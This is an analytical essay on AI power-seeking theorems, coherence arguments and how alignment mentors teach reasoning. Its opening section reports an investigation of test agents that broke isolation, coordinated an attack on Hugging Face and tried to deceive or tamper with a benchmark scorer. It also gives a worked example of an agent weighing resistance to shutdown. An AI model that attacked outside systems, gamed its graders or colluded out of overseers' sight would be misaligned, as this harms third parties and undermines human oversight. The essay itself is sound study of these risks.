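In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing behaved much worse. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. METR, an AI safety group that evaluates AI systems, investigated with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did.

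OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, so they were not trying to steal the answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they set out to deceive or tamper with the scorer. Many hoped that Hugging Face would hold clues to how it worked. In fact, OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

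METR used AI models to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
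| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check this classification closely. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

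Much of this resembles Omohundro's account of the chess-playing robot. Access and credentials are useful for many purposes, and the agents gathered them without always knowing how they would help. But some agents carried out experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others cheat. Bostrom's thesis allows for this, because survival is only a means in his account, and an agent that cares about the group may serve its goal by giving up its own run. However, since the thesis can explain both self-preservation and self-sacrifice, it predicts little unless we know the agent's goal.

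The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A few showed more restraint. One refused to join the attack, and another, which had helped to start it, vetoed a plan to email a researcher under a pretext. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

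Commenters on a forum post of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* drew different lessons from it. One wrote that people had predicted this sort of behaviour long ago, though not its details. Another thought the benchmark itself was a significant cause, because an agent with an impossible task has nothing to gain by playing fair. Several complained that OpenAI had limited the investigation to one week of activity and seven questions, and could redact parts of the report. METR could not run experiments on the main model, and its remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

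Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that the agents' goal was to get the answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with known cheating from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra worries that a future group of agents might put the same effort into deceiving people instead of a scorer, and gradually gain control of the company that runs them. One commenter described the incident more simply, as the system trying very hard to complete its task. The two views are compatible, since Omohundro's robot was also just trying very hard to win at chess.

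### From one incident to most goals

The attack makes it more plausible that capable AI systems will acquire access that nobody meant them to have. It gives much less support to the orbit count, which concerns the share of possible goals that favour such behaviour. The 700 attackers were copies of two models, had the same kind of task and read each other's messages, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. If 700 copies of one vacuum cleaner all avoid the off switch, we learn something about the goal they share, but not how often training would produce a goal like it.

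We need to test whether training produces goals in even roughly the proportions of an orbit. Suppose one theory is that training leaves systems with more or less random goals, and another is that it teaches them to want passing scores. Both predict that agents with impossible tasks will look for more access, so the attack is evidence for both over a theory that agents keep to their instructions. The motives that METR found fit the second theory much better, because it would be very odd for 97 out of 100 agents to take an interest in the scorer if their goals were random.

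Good behaviour in today's models also doesn't refute the usual claim about power-seeking, which is about systems that can foresee an attempt to stop them and can prevent it. Suppose an agent's goal gives it 6 points if it accepts shutdown now, 10 if it resists successfully, and 0 if it resists and fails. It does better by resisting only if its chance of success is above 60%. With the same goal, a weak agent with a 5% chance will accept shutdown and a stronger one with a 90% chance will resist.

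Good behaviour is still informative when misbehaviour would have worked. In the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the models could have taken the shortcuts, but most almost never did. This is evidence that the models are reluctant to break a rule for a small gain. It is weaker evidence of how a model would behave if the gain were large, or if its training had rewarded it for getting round rules.

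### The dispute over Amodei's essay

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei objected to the belief that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He wrote that it mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. In his view, one of its hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic's researchers had found them to be far more psychologically complex. He did not dismiss the danger, and offered a more moderate account of how power-seeking could arise.

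One critic replied in an online discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about the world, and that it already gives useful models of economics, markets, biology and computer security. The critic argued that if today's AI systems show little of it, that is because they aren't yet very powerful. Another participant objected that the idea's success in economics doesn't justify extending it to any field one likes, and that someone needs to measure how well each theory fits reality.

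The examples from outside AI are good evidence that things like money and territory help with many different goals, a claim Thorstad calls Goal Realization. The examples also support Goal Pursuit where competition removes agents that don't pursue such things. For example, a firm that ignores its costs may go bankrupt. But a language model isn't removed in this way for ignoring a chance to gain power, and its developers may prefer a model that ignores such chances.

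A defender of Amodei made a related point about a programming agent. Such an agent might understand that taking over the world would raise the chance of finishing its software, and still just write the code. Its training would have taught it to do the things that produce good code, not to search for whatever action makes success most likely. People work in both ways. Reaching the Moon requires planning backwards from the goal, but an expert often sees what to do without such planning. The defender thought that language models mostly resemble the expert, but admitted that this argument was too weak to rely on when building a very powerful system.

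The behaviour of the Hugging Face agents supports part of each side's argument. The agents helped one another to their own detriment and sometimes hesitated on moral grounds, so "monomaniacal" describes them poorly. But they also planned an attack on another company by working backwards from the goal of a passing score, and their hesitation rarely stopped them.

The critic also argued that building a powerful system that didn't seek power wouldn't matter much, because somebody else could then build a stronger one that did. The defender accepted that this might happen but considered it a different argument, about people reckless enough to build a power-seeking system. It belongs with the last of the four questions that Bales and colleagues ask, which is why anyone would build and deploy dangerous systems. No experiment on a model's preferences can answer that question.

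## How does a theorem's claim grow in naming, summary and citation?

Amodei complained that people mistake a vague argument for definitive proof. The power-seeking theorems do have proofs, but people can still be wrong about what Turner and colleagues proved. Most people hear of the result through a title, an abstract, a forum post or a sentence in someone else's paper, rather than by working through a proof about Markov decision processes.

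### Seeking power without wanting it

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* uses the familiar words of its title in unfamiliar senses. Turner and colleagues write POWER in capitals when they mean the formal quantity, but the title has the ordinary word, and the two sound the same in conversation.

To seek something normally means to try to get it. The paper instead defines seeking POWER by where an action leads, whatever the agent is trying to get. A vacuum cleaner that goes to the fork only because the kitchen is dusty therefore counts as seeking POWER, even though the POWER it gains is incidental to its goal.

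"Tend to" usually describes a habit, but in the theorem it describes a count of reward functions. A vacuum cleaner that ranks A highest has no inclination to go right, even though most of the orderings favour going right. One commenter pointed out that the theorems show that someone who picks agents from the whole collection will mostly get power-seekers, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent is likely to be one.

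### From "malign" to a conjecture

An early draft of the same paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), used much stronger wording. Turner asked whether most agents would gather resources and avoid shutdown, and wrote that Theorem 49 "answers yes" to both. Turner concluded that the theorem implies the farsighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents in the real world "are malign". But the theorem covered only finite, deterministic environments in which every state's reward comes from the same distribution.

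By Theorem 49, labelled "Power is roughly instrumentally convergent", a set of options that contributes much more power than another is also much more likely to contain the best option. In Turner's example, a set that contributes a hundred times as much is at least fifty times as likely to contain it. But a set's contribution is the probability that it contains the best option, multiplied by what that option earns on average when it does, so the result is less of a discovery about power than it sounds. Suppose the vacuum cleaner hardly discounts the future and has uniform rewards. The best of the three endings is worth 3/4 on average. Going right is best two-thirds of the time, so it contributes 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/2, and going left contributes 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The contributions have the same two-to-one ratio as the probabilities because both probabilities are multiplied by 3/4.

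The theorem is close to the tautology that options which are often optimal are often optimal. Turner warned that a set's contribution differs from the POWER of the state it leads to. On Ofer's one-way street, driving on from the first position contributes four times as much "power" as staying there, but leads to a state with less POWER.

To apply the theorem to shutdown, Turner added a premise in part of one sentence, writing that "familiarity with the mechanics of POWER" suggests that being switched off contributes very little. The draft also contains cautions, such as that POWER can't feasibly be calculated for any non-trivial environment, but readers will probably remember the word "malign" better than the cautions.

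The published version changed "agents" in the title to "policies" and presented the claim about resources as a conjecture. Turner and colleagues also added that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". These corrections did not reach everyone who had read the earlier text. Ofer mentioned an influential critic of AI safety arguments who seemed to have concluded from an earlier version that the paper formalised the instrumental convergence thesis. In Ofer's view, the paper dealt with only one item on Bostrom's list, self-preservation.

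Ofer had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and thought people should not use it for outreach or cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. To understand what the theorems prove, a reader needs about 20 formal definitions that build on one another, and Ofer argued that without a plain explanation the theorems looked more impressive than they were. Turner agreed that nobody should cite the paper as such a proof, but he thought the warning was no longer needed, though it had been useful a year earlier for a very different paper. Turner said that "[a]t some point, you're hedging too much", and that he had since hedged more carefully than most authors he could recall.

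Another reader stated the main conditions in two sentences, so a short explanation was possible, and Turner agreed that the paper needed a clearer one. Turner did hedge, but a warning that the theorem doesn't cover superintelligent agents does not help readers work out which environments it does cover.

Authors can omit a theorem's conditions even when summarising their own work. In the abstract of their sequel, Turner and Tadepalli summarise the 2021 result: "In fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power". This leaves out the required symmetries, and without that condition the claim is false of the one-way street, where a driver can observe everything. In a blog post, Turner wrote that the theorems hold for the "vast, vast, vast majority" of variants of every utility function, but the proofs guarantee a majority that large only where there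 is a vast number of suitable swaps.

Turner's own doubts were about reward. After writing *Reward is not the optimization target*, he decided that the 2021 paper "super strongly" made the mistake he was attacking, and that the sequel made it less so. He added disclaimers to the older paper, which he thought left it "at least passable in this regard". Whenever he imagined posting the sequel, he felt that doing so would "just make it worse", because he considered the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly misguided. He posted it anyway. He still found the theory beautiful and thought the sequel was better than the original for explaining power-seeking to machine-learning researchers.

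A disclaimer only helps people who open the paper. One reader of Turner and Tadepalli admitted to putting it off for too long because they were "afraid of the math". Until such readers get to the mathematics, they have to rely on the title and on what other people write about the paper.

### Fourteen versions of one premise

The coherence argument spread with even less reference to a proof. Thornley's essay, posted under the name EJT, ends with quotations from fourteen papers and posts that he thinks repeat the error. The earliest is a 2007 paper in which Omohundro offered his own derivation of the expected utility theorem, "based solely on avoiding vulnerabilities". In *The Basic AI Drives*, he instead attributes the link between vulnerabilities and expected utility to the "remarkable" theorem of microeconomics, so a reader would think that economists had proved it.

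Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents one theorem as "a large family". It works through several examples of self-defeating behaviour, then refers readers to Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as examples of the professional-grade theorems. It concludes that if we can't view your behaviour as having the right shape, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". But Cox's theorem has nothing to do with losses, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. Readers who accepted the examples and trusted the named theorems for the rest would not have noticed the gap between those theorems and the conclusion.

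Later writers summarised Yudkowsky's essay, and sceptics also repeated the premise. Shah, while arguing that coherence does not imply goals, wrote that if you depart from the theory "you must be executing a dominated strategy". Grace said something similar in her reply to him. Both were arguing about what follows from the premise, so neither had much reason to check it.

One post in Thornley's list, on money pumps, says that readers are vulnerable "only to the extent" that they deviate from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which means that obeying the axioms keeps them safe. The next sentence begins "In other words" and says that using other decision theories is bad for their wealth. That doesn't follow, because people who deviate from the axioms may never lose money as a result.

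Some critics thought Thornley had exaggerated too. One was "very confident" that almost nobody Thornley quoted believed that every sufficiently advanced AI would maximise expected utility. It is easy to imagine a powerful system that breaks the axioms only in some trivial case that never arises. Yudkowsky himself had written that one could, with difficulty, design a superintelligence that consistently believed logical falsehoods. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that any agent which isn't an expected utility maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

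In the quotations, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Shah state the weaker claim, and Grace adds that the situations "may not arise". Few of the passages include a claim about what every advanced AI will be like. Thornley is right that the premise is widespread, but his critics are right that many people who repeated it didn't draw the whole conclusion from it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem all assume Completeness, so their agreement can't support it. Agreement between independent results would be good evidence. Yudkowsky describes the theorems as many spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure, and treats their agreement as the evidence, whatever any single one proves. He also complained about people who look up one theorem and ask how it is relevant, and thought they would understand utility only after doing exercises he did not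 know how to prescribe.

### Two citations from 2026

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) repeats the key sentence of the 2021 abstract almost word for word: certain environmental symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power. The sentence reports the theorem accurately, but it stands alone as a paragraph, with no explanation of the symmetries or of "tend to", under a heading that ends "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals". The theorem takes a reward function as given and compares the policies that would be optimal for it and for its variants, so it doesn't address how systems develop goals.

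The heading is stronger than the surrounding text, where capable systems only "might" develop such goals. Pierucci and colleagues also cite a review that found no clear examples of fully intentional power-seeking in current systems. They attribute this to the systems probably not being sophisticated enough yet, not to errors in the theoretical predictions. That may be so, but the theorem implies no prediction about those systems that their behaviour could test.

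In *The Veto Variable*, which argues that human oversight hinders almost any fixed goal, Clark describes the theorems much more precisely. He notes that the 2021 theorem is about most reward functions, under symmetry assumptions, and that "tends to" in the sequel is not a fact "about any fixed agent". He then summarizes power-seeking as "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". Those settings are optimal policies, goals that fit their training under certain assumptions, and simulations in small grid worlds. His introduction is looser still, and lists power-seeking among tendencies that are "in some cases emergent properties of current systems".

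Clark states the claim most accurately next to the mathematics and more strongly the further he gets from it. Little in his paper depends on the stronger wording, because his main argument doesn't use a distribution over goals. He is also unusually clear about coherence. He openly assumes complete preferences, without claiming to derive them from a theorem, and notes that his argument doesn't cover an agent with the kind of preference gaps Thornley describes.

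### Mnemonics and "mathiness"

Researchers complained about misleading names long before these theorems. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected to programmers who named a program's main loop something like UNDERSTAND. Such a programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later listed the lure of such names among the common fallacies about AI.

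The power-seeking theorem can also be stated without the word "power". If one action leaves open a set of options containing a relabelled copy of everything a second action leaves open, then, given the other conditions, the first action is optimal for at least as many relabellings of any reward function as the second. This is still interesting, but nobody would conclude from it alone that a machine will resist its owners. They would first want to know what the options are and whether real goals resemble random relabellings.

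In 2015 the economist Paul Romer coined "mathiness" for writing that looks like mathematical theory but only loosely links its words to its symbols. He contrasted it with Robert Solow's theory of growth, in which "capital" stood for a variable in the equations and also for machines and buildings that people could count. POWER is tightly linked to its equation but more loosely to the world, because, as Turner conceded in his draft, nobody can calculate it for a realistic environment.

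Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt applied Romer's word "mathiness" to machine-learning papers in a 2018 critique. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. It includes a theorem about convex problems, in which any point that is the best in its neighbourhood is the best overall, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. They also criticised technical terms that appeal to readers because of their everyday meanings.

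The charge of mathiness fits the 2019 draft well, because the draft moves from finite environments to "malign" agents. It fits the published paper much less well. That paper states its conditions, and even Thorstad, one of its main critics, has called the results mathematically sophisticated and rigorous. The problem with coherence is that nobody had produced the theorem, rather than that a theorem was loosely linked to the world.

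Turner came to think the problem was general. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (Turner, 2024), he quotes McDermott and lists terms that he thinks mislead people, among them "reward", "optimal", "utility", "agents" and his own "power-seeking". He also wrote that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to subtle word games. His revised version, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, omits that sentence and makes the narrower claim that bad habits have held back clear thinking about alignment. In both versions, he grants that some of the terms "have real benefits".

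### In defence of vivid names

Simplified models and borrowed words are normal in science. Physicists took "force" and "work" from everyday speech, and students soon learn that someone standing still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it. A model can also be useful before anyone has stated exactly where it applies. When Ofer asked why theorems about this set of environments were worth proving, Turner compared the question to asking why he had bought a hammer he now used regularly.

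Several people who replied to *Dreams of AI alignment* agreed that the terms were suggestive but denied that the case for risk depended on them. One proposed criticising arguments instead of vocabulary. If a loaded word has led someone to a false conclusion, a critic should be able to replace it with a neutral phrase and show where the reasoning fails. Until a critic has done so, it is fairer to assume that a person who says "expectation" means a weighted average and not a feeling of anticipation.

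Another commenter tried this on Cotra's argument about how a trained system might come to seize control. Turner thought the argument relied heavily on the word "reward", but the commenter claimed it would be just as good with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" instead. The premise about unexploitable agents fails the same kind of test, because if we replace "coherence theorems" with the names of particular theorems, none of them has the conclusion the argument needs.

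Neutral phrases can also mislead. One reply pointed out that nobody has a satisfying general account of agency or belief, so replacing "optimal" with a long phrase about an agent's imputed beliefs may only hide the confusion. Another recommended asking for a typical example and following the argument through it. If someone claims that an unbounded optimiser will want to take over the world, the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. Whether anything like current AI would want shoes in that way is easier to discuss than the meaning of "optimiser".

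Turner replied that he had inferred confusion from more than vocabulary. After noticing the words, he had talked to the people who used them and found matching mistakes in their reasoning. He thought such language was especially bad for new researchers, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to it. Even an experienced reader can struggle to keep a loose term and its possible meanings apart. One commenter who tries to do so throughout an argument said it takes so much working memory that it is basically impossible when tired.

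## How do mentors teach the step from assumptions to the world?

Mentors could teach newcomers to notice the loose language that Turner complained about, but it is hard to tell how often mentors do this. The public evidence is mainly exercises, advice essays, one set of application questions and a few written debates. These show what some researchers recommend, but not what most mentors do with their students or whether the students reason better as a result.

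The application questions appear in *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, a post from October 2022. Hebbar was a mentor for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced researchers. Applicants to work with him and his colleague Nate Soares had to answer the questions first, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) planned to award prizes for excellent answers. The questions select students rather than teach them, but they show which skills one mentor wanted.

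We can learn even less about teaching from finished research. EJT notes at the top of the essay on coherence theorems that it came out of a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, but doesn't describe the fellowship or say who suggested looking up the theorems.

The two most detailed records are arguments in which one researcher tried to change how another reasoned from theory to conclusions about machines. Neither pair was officially mentor and student.

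### Ngo, Turner and the spherical cow

In a 2020 online discussion, Ngo questioned a claim by Turner, then a doctoral student working on the power-seeking theorems, that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent developed. An agent that was already highly intelligent and able to plan, but had no goals yet, would probably develop such goals if trained on a random reward function. A network that started with random settings would more likely get stuck early and never learn to think about goals at all.

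Turner agreed that he had been talking about optimal policies and that the route to them matters too. Ngo then said that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He gave the example of human reproduction, for which the optimal policy would be the best possible arrangement of neurons. A person who had it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Ngo didn't think this helps predict what people actually do.

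Turner disagreed. He pointed out that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy, so anyone who thinks a design would be dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should explain why. He also thought optimal behaviour was a sensible place to start because it is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour. But he admitted in a footnote that the convergence proofs are for algorithms that keep a separate entry for each state, and that nobody uses these algorithms for serious applications. Ngo answered that people can make useful claims without knowing what is optimal. He knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

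Turner compared the dispute to the joke about modelling a cow as a sphere, with himself explaining how spherical cows roll downhill and Ngo replying that real cows aren't spheres. He thought it better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences are important enough to model. Ngo replied that some simplified models leave people understanding less than they did before, and that Turner hadn't shown that his wasn't one of them. In Ngo's version of the joke, the model gives the cow infinite weight, so it seems to predict that the cow will roll down the hill but really predicts that the hill will fall into the cow. He saw an optimal policy as "a cheat sheet", something altogether different from skill rather than an imprecise description of it.

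Turner said that one can predict what a clever agent won't do without knowing what it will do, just as he could be sure that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. He argued that if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too, even if its behaviour isn't optimal. Ngo didn't want to continue the debate but sketched a further objection. He said that instrumental convergence concerns how trained agents pursue the goals they have learned, which may be very different from reward functions. For example, training might readily produce agents that follow rules and hardly ever produce agents that plan. Turner called this a good point but said it was different from Ngo's original concern.

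Turner later added a note to the discussion, writing that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that not listening to him had been "a serious error" that made Turner's own work much less useful. He still found the theorems interesting, but as results about the goals inside an agent that plans rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

The note doesn't show that starting with an idealized model was a mistake. Turner's remark about clever but imperfect agents is close to what he and Tadepalli later proved about retargetable agents. Ngo's most damaging point was about learned goals, because he identified a specific premise, that what an agent wants resembles a reward function, and described how it could be false. The objection that a model is unrealistic applies to every model, so it doesn't help a student decide which ones to give up.

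### Homework on money pumps

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky held a series of long text conversations, moderated by Soares, about how hard it will be to align advanced AI. At one point Ngo asked what a human's utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky suggested the kind of homework that might help Ngo understand utility as he did. One set of exercises might present agents, including people, whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility. Ngo would have to work out how to pump money out of each agent, or find money it would pass up, and do this "a few dozen times". Yudkowsky added that he would guess what the homework would teach him and change his mind straight away, but that most people insist on learning the hard way.

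Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was deeper evidence for it than anything in economics, since creatures that evolution had trained to run around the savanna also went to the Moon. Ngo asked again for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's deep predictions rarely look new, because people have already made shallow versions of them. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops people from making money one way, they will look for another.

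Ngo accepted that most of the predictions wouldn't be new, but he expected a powerful theory to produce some surprises, as the theory of evolution has. When Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction made by the notion of probability, Ngo mentioned applications of the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many random quantities behave. Yudkowsky replied that he should then be able to count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, though he thought this was too easy a way to win the point.

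They also disagreed about what to do when no such test is available. Ngo said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that predictions which could fail are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples to learn from, natural selection and human beings, so one has to reason about them as well as one can. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and should walk that way, but less confidently than someone with a map.

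Yudkowsky wanted a student to grasp a deep pattern well enough to recognise it in unfamiliar cases, which takes practice, as chess does. Ngo wanted the student to demand a test of whether the pattern is really there. Yudkowsky's aim can get in the way of Ngo's, because suddenly seeing a pattern everywhere feels much the same whether or not the student is right.

The money-pump homework could have this problem. If a teacher assigns only agents that someone can exploit, the student will succeed every time and conclude that every departure from expected utility is exploitable. The assignment should also include the agent that wants apples and bananas and follows Thornley's rule. The student would look for a money pump aimed at the gaps in its preferences and wouldn't find one, so the homework would test the claim as well as teach it.

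One commenter on the conversations tried to make the kind of advance prediction Ngo had asked for. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into B and B back into A, because they sometimes have too much of one and sometimes too much of the other. The commenter predicted that, at any given time, every substance in the cell can be assigned a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose turning A into B uses up a unit of fuel. If both reactions ran at once, B would have to be worth at least as much as A and the fuel together, and A would have to be worth at least as much as B. This is impossible if the fuel is worth anything, so the cell should run only one of them at a time.

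The commenter had seen no data on this, and expected any exception to do something useful that biologists hadn't yet understood. Another reader thought this made the theory sound impossible to refute. The commenter answered that this expectation was a further prediction, and that if biologists examined an exception and found nothing new going on, it would be "a very big strike" against the theory. So the theory can be tested, though the claim being tested is modest. Success would show that natural selection has removed one kind of waste from metabolism, much as the money pump for cyclic preferences would suggest. It would not be evidence that selection removes preferential gaps, or that a machine will resist shutdown.

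### Writing out what the theorem requires

The easiest method to copy is EJT's, which is to look up each theorem and restate what it proves. This takes patience but little mathematics. The restatement has to avoid suggestive names, or the student may repeat the unproved part of the claim.

One of Hebbar's problems is similar. The applicant summarises a piece of alignment research in 100 words or fewer, then uses up to another 100 to explain "what properties of reality are required for that idea to work". For the theorem on optimal policies, the summary would be about relabelled rewards. If the idea is that trained machines will avoid shutdown, the explanation would have to include the premise, absent from the proof, that training produces goals typical of their orbits.

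McDermott's advice to call a program's loop G0034 protects against suggestive words, but mathematicians may need a different warning, against trusting an idea because it is written in symbols. Shimi (2021) wrote *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* for people who, like Shimi, come from mathematics or theoretical computer science. "Deconfusion" is MIRI's word for learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (quoted in *Deconfusion*). Shimi describes a temptation to rush to a mathematical definition, study it, and forget the idea it was supposed to capture. Shimi had done this with goal-directedness until a colleague pointed it out. Shimi recommends being extremely suspicious of any feeling of certainty about a formalisation, imagining that the formalisation has already failed and looking for where, and trying to explain the idea without mathematics.

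Once the assumptions are written down, a student can look for real systems that violate them. Ngo later put together a few dozen exercises for people who already knew the basics of alignment. In one of the hardest, students rederive proofs from several papers, including Turner's on power-seeking and one on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. For the debate paper and one other, students must also explain what the proofs assume about how close to optimal the agents are, and how those assumptions might fail in practice. The exercise doesn't include this question for Turner's proofs, although Ngo had raised much the same question with Turner.

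Even a model answer can skip the step from assumptions to the world. Another of Ngo's exercises is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants from what the person does, doesn't solve the alignment problem. One reader complained that the answer provided made a number of assumptions about agents and utility functions, and couldn't see how these gave any reason to expect a machine trained this way to kill people. The reader's own answer was that human overseers can't give a good enough signal to a machine far more capable than they are. This answer is easier to check because it is a claim about what would go wrong in training.

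In Hebbar's first problem, applicants choose a proposal for aligning AI and a specific task, such as guarding a diamond in a vault, and describe the training in as much detail as they can. They then take two or three items from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. For each item, they explain what it means for their proposal, whether it seems valid, and what kinds of setup would make it invalid.

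*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) turns the search for weak points into a game for two players, which one person can also play alone. Builder argues that a plan is safe and has to state every assumption. Breaker can respond with a plausible case in which an assumption is false, or with a case in which all the assumptions are true and the plan still ends badly, which shows that the argument has a gap. Builder then adds an assumption or a more detailed argument, and the game continues.

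The game works just as well on an argument that AI is dangerous. Suppose Builder argues from the orbit count that a trained vacuum cleaner will avoid shutdown. Breaker can describe one whose reward function ranks shutdown highest, which the theorem allows. Builder then has to add that training rarely produces such a goal, and they can discuss whether that is true.

### Toy cases and tests

A student who can't think of a counterexample can try to build one. Liu, in *How to ground your ideas?* (2026), says that students often propose conclusions offhand, with no intention of testing them. Liu encourages them to turn the idea into a toy model, such as a small dataset or task, for quick experiments. Some students find this beneath them or think it loses what made the idea attractive. When studying other people's arguments, Liu also alters the toy model to try to make the argument fail, because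 someone who only looks for confirmation will tend to find it. Liu accepts that a toy model may not work the same way as the real system, but thinks it gives at least one possible explanation to start from.

Theoretical research proceeds similarly, with thought experiments and small examples in place of data, according to one researcher who wrote up long conversations with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Theorists ask whether all the cases considered so far share some property that their reasoning relies on, and whether everything else has that property too. The mathematician Terence Tao has described progress on major problems in much the same way. Mathematicians find a method that works in a few cases, notice that it relies on a certain property, conjecture that the property holds in general, and then discover counterexamples.

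This habit could have exposed the gap in the coherence argument much earlier. Omohundro's traveller and Gustafsson's professor both have a definite preference between any two of their options. Someone who noticed this would naturally ask about an agent that has no definite preference between some pair of options, and would soon think of an example like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

The same researcher recommends making two toy models of one real situation to see whether they lead to the same answer. Including or omitting Ofer's log of button presses gives such a pair. The vacuum cleaner tends to stay on in the model without the log but not in the one with it, so the student learns that the conclusion depends on how one describes the house. Shimi similarly suggests making several toy models that contradict one another if possible. A commenter on Shimi's essay rarely expected to understand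 a concept well from fewer than three uses, and chose uses that were as different as possible.

A commenter on Ngo's list thought that examples like these would teach better than general statements. Instead of telling students that a physical system has several possible interpretations, a mentor could give them a simple simulated agent in a small grid. Two descriptions of the agent's goal might predict the same behavior in almost all of the grid but different behavior in the rest. Students could then move the agent to where the predictions differ and see which description was right.

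The last step is to ask what one would observe if the claim were false. One of Ngo's exercises is about whether a network plans ahead. Some researchers had tested this by giving a network more time to compute before it had to act and checking whether it did better. Students have to invent another test, which is harder than arguing about whether a network "really" plans and requires them to decide what they mean by planning.

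### What does a capable agent contain?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes good practice because its title is easy to misread. The paper proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, one can work out from its policy how its environment behaves. A world model here is any sufficiently accurate set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Does it follow that the agent stores such a model internally, where someone could read it?

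Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a house with a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time when the robot pushes it. We can work out this probability from the robot's choices. We let it either press a red button first, and succeed if the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button first, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its first move is a bet. If k is 50, it should press blue, and if k is 90, it should press red. A perfect agent switches from blue to red when k goes from 69 to 70, which gives us the probability of 70 out of 100. We can do the same for every other action and state.

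An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. Let P be the true probability and P̂ the estimate. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

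For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.065. If the agent does only half as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the error is at most about 0.09. Making the estimate ten times as accurate requires goals about a hundred times as long.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. With n = 101, the error for an event that happens once in a thousand attempts could be more than four times the event's probability, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues also prove that no useful bound exists for agents that only pursue immediate results. A robot whose goal is to be in the kitchen on its next move will push the door if that is its best chance, whether the door opens 30% or 90% of the time.

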